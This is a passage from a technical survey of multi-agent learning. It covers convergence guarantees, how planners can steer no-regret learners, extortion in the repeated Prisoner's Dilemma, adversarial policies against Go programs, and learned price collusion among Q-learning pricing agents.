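The opponents don't have to stop changing. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors changes each of its probabilities by at most 0.0001 a round, so the average reward for rock changes by at most 0.0002. If a Q-learner with γ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.01 updated its estimate for rock every round, the estimate would lag behind the true average by at most about 0.0002/0.01 = 0.02, apart from noise. If it tried rock only once in 100 rounds, the lag could reach 2, the whole range of possible rewards. The opponent therefore has to change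 slowly relative to how often the learner updates its least-tried action.

Two-timescale learning creates this difference in speed through the learning rates. The fast player might use a rate of 1/n^0.6 in round n and the slow player 1/n. Both rates satisfy the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, but the slow player's rate is 2.5% of the fast player's after 10,000 rounds and 1% after 100,000. Vivek Borkar showed in 1997 how to analyse this process. The fast player treats the slow one as fixed and approaches a best reply to its current policy. The slow player sees an opponent who has already adapted, so it is like a single learner in an environment that responds to its policy.

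Whether the slow player settles depends on how the fast player responds. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher is slow and the opponent is fast. If the matcher shows heads more than half the time, the opponent switches to tails, and the matcher's gradient steps lower its probability of heads. The reverse happens if the matcher shows heads less than half the time. With shrinking steps, the matcher therefore approaches a 50% probability of heads, while the opponent may keep switching between heads and tails.

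Mandal credits Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues with the first finite-sample guarantee for independent policy gradient in two-player zero-sum games with several states. Their 2020 result uses two timescales and covers the slow player's policies on average over training. In practice, deciding which player will learn slowly takes some coordination.

### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Holds alone | Survives in | Fails in |
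|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret, for methods that bound it against any payoffs | Bandits | All finite one-state games | Many games in which others' learning changes the transitions |
| Average play approaches an optimum or Nash equilibrium | Bandits, with a no-regret method | Two-player zero-sum games; elsewhere only the set of coarse correlated equilibria | General games, such as Shapley's |
| The last iterate converges | Bandits, with exact policy gradient | Zero-sum games with optimistic or suitably regularised steps; near strict equilibria | Zero-sum games with plain steps, or with optimal rules that see only the opponent's average action |
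| Policy gradient finds the best policy | Finite MDPs, with exact gradients | Markov potential games with small steps, but only as convergence to an equilibrium | Some linear-quadratic games |
| Q-values become correct | Finite MDPs | Games where the others have stopped or learn much more slowly | Games where all learn at similar speeds, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma at γ = 0.8 |

### When the environment responds as well

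In all these games, the rules stay fixed while the players learn. Sahitaj and colleagues drop this assumption too. Their example is AI assistants that gradually change their users' preferences, which competing assistants may then exploit. In their model, the players' joint policy determines the rewards and transition probabilities, and each resulting game is a Markov potential game.

They call a joint policy a performatively stable equilibrium if no player could gain by changing alone in the game that the joint policy has produced. A Nash equilibrium is harder to achieve, because it also counts how the game would respond to the change. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment's response is at most proportional to the change in policy. They also prove that any such equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium. With S states, no player can gain more than

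(1/(1 − γ)) × ( ω_r + γ × ω_P × √S/(1 − γ) )

where ω_r and ω_P limit how strongly the rewards and transitions respond. With four states, γ = 0.9 and both limits at 0.001, this is 0.19, on a scale where returns can't exceed 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 19.9 out of a possible 100, so even a weak response can matter to far-sighted players.

For ordinary policy gradient, the proof leaves an error that doesn't vanish with more training. In the first of these examples, with two players and two actions each, this error term exceeds two million, so the bound is uninformative unless the response is almost zero. Natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's advantage over the current policy, much as multiplicative weights does. It has a better guarantee, that at least one of the first T joint policies is nearly stable, with an error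 proportional to 1/√T. If the method's resting points are isolated, the last iterate also converges to an exactly stable equilibrium, though the proof doesn't bound how long this takes.

Averaging is less useful here than usual, because even players with low regret by this standard may have an unstable average policy. Deploying that average would produce a different game from the ones in which they learned. Mandal's mixtures avoid this problem by deploying one past policy at a time.

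Sahitaj and colleagues also ran simulations, including one of agents that must keep a safe distance from each other. Learning was generally slower when the environment responded more strongly. In the distancing game, when the environment replaced 15% of the agents' actions with others, ordinary policy gradient reached a region of stable equilibria but may have kept oscillating inside it. Natural policy gradient usually settled sooner. It settled faster still with a penalty for very small probabilities, but in some runs agents could then still have gained a lot by changing their policy alone.

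## Can others exploit an agent whose learning is stable?

A learner can keep its regret low, or settle on a fixed policy, and still lose heavily to an opponent who anticipates its behavior. An opponent who knows the learner's update rule can steer what it learns during training, and once training has stopped, an opponent can search for a policy that beats its final one. Theorists know fairly precisely which learning rules resist steering, but they have no comparable guarantee for trained policies in large games. Much of the evidence on those policies comes from attacks on Go programs.

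### Steering a learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a planner that repeatedly plays a known game against a learner. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the planner could earn per round by committing to one policy, possibly randomized, if the learner plays a best reply to it. Under mild assumptions, the planner can get as close as it likes to this value against any no-regret learner by playing a slightly adjusted version of that policy every round and waiting for the learner to find the best reply.

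Against some no-regret learners, the planner can do better. A learner is mean-based if it almost never takes an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so are several other common methods. In the game that Deng and colleagues use to show this, the planner chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the planner's payoff and then the learner's, with 0.1 in place of a number that the proof lets shrink to zero:

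| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner benefits when the learner chooses Right while the planner plays Bottom. But if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid and the planner gets −2. If the planner plays Bottom half the time or less, no column earns it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

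Now suppose that the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always takes the action with the highest total so far. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The totals show what each action would have earned the learner:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's choice from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
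| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right or Mid |

The planner earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the other 450, for a total of 900, or 0.9 a round. The learner gains 50 from Left in the first half, loses it by round 550, and ends with 0. No fixed action would have earned it more than 0, so its regret is zero.

The timing matters because if the planner kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the learner would switch to Mid and the planner would lose 2 a round. Deng and colleagues treated the learner's totals as a position that the planner can move, and left open how to compute the best route. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) points out that a profitable route may pass through positions that a fixed policy would never reach. In this example, the learner chooses Right against constant Bottom only because the planner first played Top for 500 rounds.

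### Swap regret

Swap regret extends ordinary regret to replacements that depend on what the learner did, such as "whenever I played Right, I should have played Mid". If aₜ is the learner's action in round t, then

swap regret = max over φ of Σₜ ( payoff of φ(aₜ) − payoff of aₜ )

where φ assigns a replacement to each action and the planner's moves stay as they were. In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and the planner played Bottom in all of them. Mid would have earned 1 each time, so the swap regret is 450 even though the ordinary regret is zero.

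Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the planner can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. In the rounds where the learner plays any given action, that action must be close to a best reply to the planner's average behaviour in those rounds. Otherwise, the learner would gain a lot by swapping it for another action. The planner could have committed to that average behaviour and received the same reply, so it can't average more than the Stackelberg value over those rounds.

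Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that such a learner avoids the trap by keeping a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it took that action. When it switches to Right, the record for Right is almost empty, so the 500 bad rounds for Mid no longer count against Mid. The learner soon sees that Mid is better and switches to it, and the planner then loses 2 a round.

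Researchers can convert any no-regret method into one with low swap regret. A learner with only two actions doesn't need the conversion, because low regret already implies low swap regret. Ordinary regret leaves out only one swap, exchanging the two actions, and the gain from that swap equals the gain from always playing the first action plus the gain from always playing the second.

The protection can take a long time to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the planner earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner earns a small amount ε if it plays Right against Up. All other payoffs are 0, and so is the Stackelberg value. With ε = 0.01, a learner that plays Left half the time against a planner that always plays Up has a swap regret of only 0.005 a round, but the planner earns 0.5 a round.

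### What low regret protects in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, ordinary regret is enough. The planner gains only what the learner loses, and the best fixed action in hindsight always earns the learner at least its guaranteed value. If V is the planner's value per round, then over T rounds

planner's total ≤ T × V + learner's regret

With the regret of 74 after 10,000 rounds from the earlier example, the planner gains at most 0.0074 a round above the value.

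Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *No Coin Left Behind* that a planner can collect much of this surplus from a learner that uses follow the regularized leader. Suppose the learner is the matcher in matching pennies and uses multiplicative weights with a constant η of 0.01. The planner alternates heads and tails. After each heads, the learner plays heads with probability about 0.505, so the planner earns 0.01 on average by playing tails. The learner then returns to even odds, and the planner earns 0 on average when it next plays heads. Over 10,000 rounds, the planner collects about 50.

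A smaller η reduces this gain, but the learner then takes longer to abandon bad actions, which a planner can exploit with a fixed policy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that the surplus from slow learning grows as 1/η and the surplus from alternation as ηT. Ignoring constants, both are 100 when η = 0.01 and T = 10,000 rounds. For the same T, they are 10 and 1,000 when η = 0.1, and 1,000 and 10 when η = 0.001. The total surplus grows most slowly when η is proportional to 1/√T. It is then proportional to √T, so the surplus per round goes to zero as T increases.

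### The buyer who gives up all the value

Most trade isn't zero-sum, and in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), a seller takes almost everything from a learning buyer. The seller offers one item per round. In the paper's example, the item's value to the buyer varies at random. It is worth 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the other quarter, for an average of 1/2. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

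Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of 0 and 1, and a bid of 0 wins nothing. A bid of 1 wins the item for free in the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that. The buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate total for each value the item might have. When the item is worth 1/4, bidding 1 gains 1/4 a round at first and then loses 3/4 a round, so the buyer stops after round 800. When the item is worth 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 a round and then loses 1/2 a round, so the total stays above zero until the end and the buyer keeps overpaying. The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 after that, when the buyer buys half the time.

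The seller's total depends on what it can offer:

| Seller's scheme | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 300 |
| Lower bids start to win later; the buyer never bids above its value | 350 |
| Free at first, then a price of 1 | 400 |
| More options with carefully timed prices | Close to 600 |

The amount in the last row equals the item's whole value to the buyer, who is left with almost nothing. Braverman and colleagues prove the same scheme works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers, which also requires identifying who values the item most in each round.

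Braverman and colleagues note that the buyer, while overpaying for 600 rounds, has no way of knowing whether the high price is permanent. Their remedy is for the buyer to also avoid regret relative to how it would have behaved with a lower value. If it had acted as though its value were 1/4 whenever it was 1/2, it would have stopped at round 800 and kept a gain of 50 from those rounds. The scheme can't work on a buyer that avoids this regret, and the seller then can't beat the best fixed price.

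How much this matters for real auctions depends on how bidders learn. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning. That evidence doesn't show that the bidders are mean-based, which the scheme requires.

### Is there a best learning rule?

A learner that doesn't know what an opposing planner wants might look for a learning rule that no other rule dominates. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) defines one rule as dominating another if it does at least as well in the long run against every possible planner and clearly better against at least one. Multiplicative weights and other forms of follow the regularized leader are dominated in some games, but rules with no swap regret never are.

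The proof represents each rule by its menu, the set of long-run mixtures of joint actions that a planner can produce by playing against it. All rules with no swap regret have the same menu, and every no-regret rule's menu contains it. A mean-based rule's menu also has other outcomes, such as the one that earned 0.9 a round in the example.

A larger menu sometimes helps the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner uses a rule that the planner can steer. So there are infinitely many undominated rules, and the best choice depends on the opponents a learner expects. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) gives an efficient method for constructing the best no-regret rule when the learner knows the probability of each type of opponent. Under this rule, the learner offers each type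 an outcome chosen for it and switches to a rule with no swap regret if the opponent deviates.

Protection is harder to get outside this two-player setting:

- In games with private information or several stages, ordinary swap regret isn't enough. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, define a stronger version that is both necessary and sufficient, and give efficient methods for keeping it low.
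- A learner with a limited budget can't guarantee even low ordinary regret, as *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes, because it must decide whether to spend now or save for rounds it can't foresee.
- Several learners can each have no swap regret and still be open to steering as a group. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers facing the owner of an online marketplace. They construct rules that protect the group, but the rules compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the researchers prove that no efficient method is likely to exist.

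Having more learners to steer doesn't always help a planner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which a planner facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value, because the learners can settle on correlated behaviour instead of a Nash equilibrium.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A planner can also exploit a learner by using a fixed policy that reacts to the learner's moves. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered such policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that these policies depend only on the previous round and force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs.

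With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects), one such policy is:

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates | Change from its previous move | (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the other defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
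| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column averages zero too. Therefore, whatever the other player does,

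extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × ( other's average − 1 )

The factor of 3 is the extortion factor. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that an extortioner never earns less than its opponent, and that a factor of 1 gives tit-for-tat.

If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then earns about 3.73 a round, and the other player earns 1.91. If the other player always defects, both end up earning 1 a round. Because the extortioner's policy is fixed, a patient Q-learner that can see the previous round learns to cooperate, and its learning is stable and correct.

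A no-regret learner that ignores the effect of its own moves on its opponent would avoid extortion. Against an extortioner that cooperates 7 times in 11, defecting appears to earn 3.55 a round instead of 1.91, so the learner switches to defection. The extortioner then stops cooperating and both earn 1 a round, less than the 1.91 the learner would get by giving in. A payoff of 1 is also the Stackelberg value of the single-round game, the most a planner can get from a no-regret learner with two actions.

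A player who understands the situation can resist on purpose, since the extortioner loses three points for each point the player gives up. The 2023 paper *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" policies of this kind, which can lead an adaptive extortioner to accept a fairer split. If both players use the policy in the table, they end up with 1 each.

Human players sometimes give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer opponents with extortionate or generous policies. In long sessions where people knew the opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate opponents ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

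### Learners that anticipate learning

An extortioner uses a policy that someone has worked out in advance. A learner could find similar policies itself if it took into account how its behaviour changes what the other player learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2018, now usually called opponent shaping. Suppose player 2 is about to take a gradient step of size δ. Instead of improving its payoff V₁ against player 2's current parameters θ₂, player 1 improves

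V₁( θ₁, θ₂ + δ × ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂) )

where the gradient is with respect to θ₂. Player 1's parameters θ₁ appear twice because they affect both its own payoff and the direction of player 2's step. Foerster and colleagues use an approximation to this calculation.

In the xy game, where plain gradient steps spiral outward, this kind of anticipation makes the players converge. With δ = 0.1, the first player expects y to become y − 0.1x, so it improves x(y − 0.1x), whose slope is y − 0.2x. If both players do this with steps of 0.1, the updates are

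x ← 0.98x + 0.1y  y ← 0.98y − 0.1x

The distance from the equilibrium now halves about every 46 steps instead of doubling every 140. Unlike regularisation, anticipation doesn't move the resting point in this game.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depends on the other player. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability c after its partner cooperates, and always defects after its partner defects. Against a partner who always cooperates, player 1 earns 5 − 2c a round, so a naive learner keeps lowering c. But once c falls below one half, the partner can do better by defecting at least sometimes. A player who anticipates this keeps c just above one half, where it earns almost 4 a round and the partner earns about 1.5.

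That is exploitation, and it works because the partner only adapts. If the partner plays tit-for-tat instead, any c below 1 eventually leads both players into permanent defection, so player 1 does best with c = 1, and both earn 3. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues reported both outcomes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using a method that treats the other player's whole learning process as an environment. Their agent learned to extort naive learners, but two copies of it learned to cooperate.

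In their 2020 draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché point out that earlier learners of this type cooperated more than naive ones but needed to see each other's policy parameters. They argue that designers should care about learning equilibrium, where no designer would gain by submitting a different learning algorithm. Two algorithms can reach a Nash equilibrium of the game without being in a learning equilibrium, because one designer might do better with an algorithm that steers the other designer's algorithm.

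Their own agents learn a cooperative policy that raises the sum of both players' rewards, and a punishment policy that lowers the other player's reward. If a statistical test indicates that the other player isn't acting like a cooperative learner, the agent punishes it for a limited time. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate, but when one played a naive learner, both ended up defecting. A designer facing such an agent would therefore do better to submit a cooperative learner than a naive one.

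### Beating a superhuman Go program

After training ends, an attacker can no longer steer the agent's learning, but the policy can still have weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then one of the strongest Go programs, by training opponents specifically to beat it. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so the attacker was the only learner.

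The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat them. The most effective attack leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

The attack also worked without further training against other superhuman programs, so the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo. Human experts could learn the method and beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the underlying weakness.

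In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that showed the attack, repeatedly finding new attacks and training against them, and using a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Both studies tested programs that are now at least two years old, so the results may not apply to the strongest Go programs of 2026.

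### Why self-play can hide a weakness

KataGo learned mainly by self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. A program's score against its own copy doesn't show whether others can exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock draws every game against itself, and a player at the equilibrium also breaks even on average, but only the first is exploitable.

Beating many other players is better evidence, but it covers only opponents that someone has tried, while exploitability depends on the best possible opponent. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. If that rate is an average over both colours, the exploitability of two copies of KataGo is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. KataGo could still beat every human who played it in the normal way.

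Self-play can reduce exploitability when the learner compares its play with every alternative. In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players makes their average policies hard to exploit. But in Go, the alternatives include every complete plan for a game, and self-play tests only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose an attack takes 20 unusual moves, and the program plays each with a probability of 5%. Self-play would produce the whole sequence about once in 10²⁶ attempts. An attacker that trains against a fixed copy of the program can learn the sequence gradually, because it earns reward whenever it wins.

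Training attackers against a policy is a useful test, but it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If an attacker fails, either the policy is hard to exploit or the search missed a weakness, as happened with the Go defences that stopped known attacks and then lost to new ones.

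## Why do pricing algorithms settle on high prices, and how stable is that?

Many firms let software set their prices, and some of that software could learn from the profits it earns. If competing firms each use such a program, the programs are independent learners in a game. In simulations, their prices usually settle, often well above the competitive level. Economists disagree about why the prices are so high. The programs may be colluding in the economists' sense, with each keeping its price high because it has learned that undercutting the other would provoke retaliation. Or they may have stopped exploring before they found out that a lower price would earn more.

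### Two Q-learners set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) puts two Q-learners in a simulated market. Each sells a slightly different product that costs 1 to make, and both choose a price in every period. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both charge the competitive price, about 1.47. Their joint profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price, about 1.93. The agents choose from 15 prices, which run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

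Each agent observes both prices from the previous period, so it can respond to a price cut. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 15 actions in each, so each agent has 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor is 0.95. The agents choose prices at random at first, and their exploration rate then falls towards zero.

No theorem guarantees that two such learners converge, so Calvano and colleagues counted a session as converged once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, after about 400,000 periods when the agents explored little and several million when they explored a lot. Meeting it doesn't rule out later changes. The two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated for about two million steps before they began to oscillate, although those agents never stopped exploring.

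Prices can keep changing after the policies have settled. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, 64% of sessions ended with constant prices, 24% alternated between two pairs of prices, and 12% went through longer cycles.

They measured the outcome by

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It averaged between 70% and 90% across the learning and exploration rates they tried, and 85% in the main setting. A firm there earns about 0.22 per period under competition and 0.34 under monopoly, so the agents earned about 0.32. With three firms the gain was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

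### The forced price cut

High profits alone don't show what would happen if one firm undercut the other. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of two converged agents to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other agent followed its learned policy and cut its price too. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, it responded with about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the agent that made it.

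Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment. Profit gains were much lower when punishment couldn't work. They fell to 16% with a discount factor of 0.35 and were also modest when the agents couldn't see past prices. After a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. In about half the sessions, each agent was playing a best response to the other at the prices they actually reached. The average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%.

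### Does deviation really not pay?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and then switched learning off. They confirmed that a one-period price cut is usually unprofitable (in 92% of pairs). But when they forced an agent to raise its price, its partner also responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.

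In 89% of pairs of agents, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final price or cycle. Prices in those pairs would return after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut doesn't show that the agents have a rule against undercutting. Even pairs with random Q-values returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly than trained pairs.

Punishing a price rise is compatible with collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic collusion* that a grim trigger strategy also punishes price rises, since it competes forever after any departure from the agreed price. They still find it puzzling that agents would learn by trial and error to punish price rises.

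A more serious problem is that the forced-cut test considers only one kind of deviation, in which a firm cuts its price once and then returns to its old policy. A firm that knew how its partner would react could plan several moves ahead. In an invented example, both firms normally earn 10 a period. If one cuts its price and then resumes its old policy, it earns 12, 6 and 8 before profits return to 10, so it loses 4 overall. But if it chooses its next two prices well, it might earn 12, 9.5 and 10, and then cut again. Repeating this would earn it an average of 10.5 a period, more than the 10 it earns without deviating.

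Once one agent's policy is fixed, the other faces a Markov decision process, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate its best response exactly. Switching to that response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already playing best responses in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Most pairs were therefore stable against a one-period price cut but exploitable by a better-planned one. The agents missed the more profitable strategy because their exploration had faded before they tried it.

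These results are hard to reconcile with the average loss of 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes from the usual path and missed longer plans. They also trained their agents differently, for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. When they trained five pairs using the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best response fell to 10.4%, which is still far above 0.2%, though the sample is small.

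### A new competitor

A firm's algorithm may not face the competitor it trained against. Calvano and colleagues matched trained agents with new partners and let them continue learning without random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

When pricing agents are paired with new partners and learning is switched off, they don't return to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Agents scored 0.67 with their original partners and 0.13 with agents from other pairs. Even agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price did badly together, because their responses to other prices didn't match.

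They also matched each agent with a grim-trigger strategy that started at a cooperative price. An agent could have kept prices high by leaving its own price unchanged, but 77% of agents undercut their opponent within four periods and set off permanent competition. So the high prices recover from a brief disturbance, but they depend on the pair of policies that trained together.

### High prices without memory

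Agents that can't see past prices can't punish a price cut, but their prices can still end up high. In 2022, Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explained how this happens using the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. In the mechanism they call spontaneous coupling, each agent updates only the value of the action it takes, and because the two agents play the same rounds, their estimates tend to move together.

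An example with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects) shows how this works. Suppose γ = 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Both agents value cooperation at 2.9 and defection at 2.8, so both cooperate until the first one defects to explore:

| Round | First agent | Second agent | First agent's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) | Second agent's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) |
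|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 2.90, 3.02 | 2.61, 2.80 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 2.90, 2.82 | 2.61, 2.62 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 2.61, 2.82 | 2.61, 2.86 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 2.61, 2.64 | 2.61, 2.67 |
| 5 | defects | defects | 2.61, 2.47 | 2.61, 2.50 |
| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | 2.65, 2.47 | 2.65, 2.50 |

When both agents defect, each earns only 1, so their estimates of the value of defecting fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperating don't change while neither cooperates, so cooperating soon looks better again. The agents return to cooperation together, even though neither can see what the other did. This cooperation isn't stable against deviation, because an agent could earn 5 a round by defecting for as long as its partner cooperated.

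More exploration can end the cooperation. An agent that tries cooperating while its partner defects earns 0, which lowers its estimated value of cooperating. If that value falls below 1, the reward for mutual defection, the agent has no reason to cooperate again. This fits Banchio and Mantegazza's finding that memoryless agents learn to defect if they explore enough.

A higher learning rate can have the same effect. With a rate of 0.7, the first round would lower the second agent's value for cooperating from 2.9 to 0.87. The first agent's value would fall just as far in round 3, and both would defect from then on. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives a formula for whether memoryless learners end up cooperating or defecting as their experimentation fades away. The outcome depends on the learning rate and the payoffs. Even when these learners converge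 on cooperation, it isn't stable against deviation, because a player without memory can't retaliate.

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues tested memoryless agents in a pricing game with two identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. In one version, the agents started with optimistic Q-values, set higher than any price could justify, and didn't explore at random. Each price they tried turned out worse than expected, so they tried another, until their estimates matched their actual profits. These agents settled on high prices. Agents with neutral starting values and random exploration almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

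Calvano and colleagues call the first outcome spurious collusion. Their 2020 experiment used neutral values and random exploration, and its memoryless agents also priced almost competitively, so this kind of coupling doesn't seem to explain the high prices in that experiment.

### Optimistic starting values with memory

Agents with optimistic starting values can learn a policy that punishes defection if they can also remember the last round. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an agent playing against itself. Both players share one table of Q-values, and the first player's experience updates it. At the start, they defect regardless of what happened in the previous round.

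The proof has three phases, which are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4 each and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 1. With γ = 0.6, defecting forever is worth 2/0.4 = 5 and cooperating forever 4/0.4 = 10. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and suppose there is no random exploration. The relevant starting values are

| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
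|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 8 | 9 |

In the first phase, both players defect every round. Only the value of defecting after mutual defection changes, falling from 7 towards its true value of 5. After 17 rounds it drops below 6, and the players switch to cooperating after mutual defection.

In the second phase, they cooperate for one round. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they defect in the next round, then cooperate again, and so on. If they alternated forever, defecting after mutual cooperation would be worth

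2 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.6² × 2 + 0.6³ × 4 + … = 6.875

The value of defecting therefore falls from 9 towards 6.875. After eight rounds it is below 8, and the players now prefer to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well.

In the third phase, the agents cooperate every round. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 8 towards 10, so they don't switch again. They have learned win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy of cooperating if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defecting otherwise.

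In this example, the theorem requires the starting value of cooperating after mutual defection to be between 5 and 6.875. If it started below 5, the players would never leave the first phase. The starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between 6.875 and 10, and higher than the starting value of defecting after mutual defection. If it started below 6.875, the players would keep alternating forever.

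The players must also be patient enough. A player who defects against this policy gains 5 − 4 = 1 in that round. Both players then defect in the next round, which costs the deviator 4 − 2 = 2, or 1.2 after discounting, and after that they cooperate again. Defecting is therefore unprofitable here, and would be for any γ above 0.5. In general, γ must exceed

(lone defector's payoff − payoff from mutual cooperation) / (payoff from mutual cooperation − payoff from mutual defection)

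With the payoffs in the coupling example this ratio is 2/2 = 1, so no discount factor would be high enough.

Bertrand and colleagues prove a weaker result for agents that explore at random. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the players will with high probability reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy of the second phase. In their simulations, cooperation failed when the exploration rate was 0.2. Deep Q-networks that had first trained against a random opponent also learned win-stay, lose-shift.

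Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium after every history, so the theorem shows that, without exploration, the players converge to a strategy from which no player can gain by deviating. But the proof relies on the players sharing a table, so that they change policy at the same moment, whereas competing firms would have separate tables. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables also cooperate most of the time, though they keep switching between strategies.

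### Too slow to matter?

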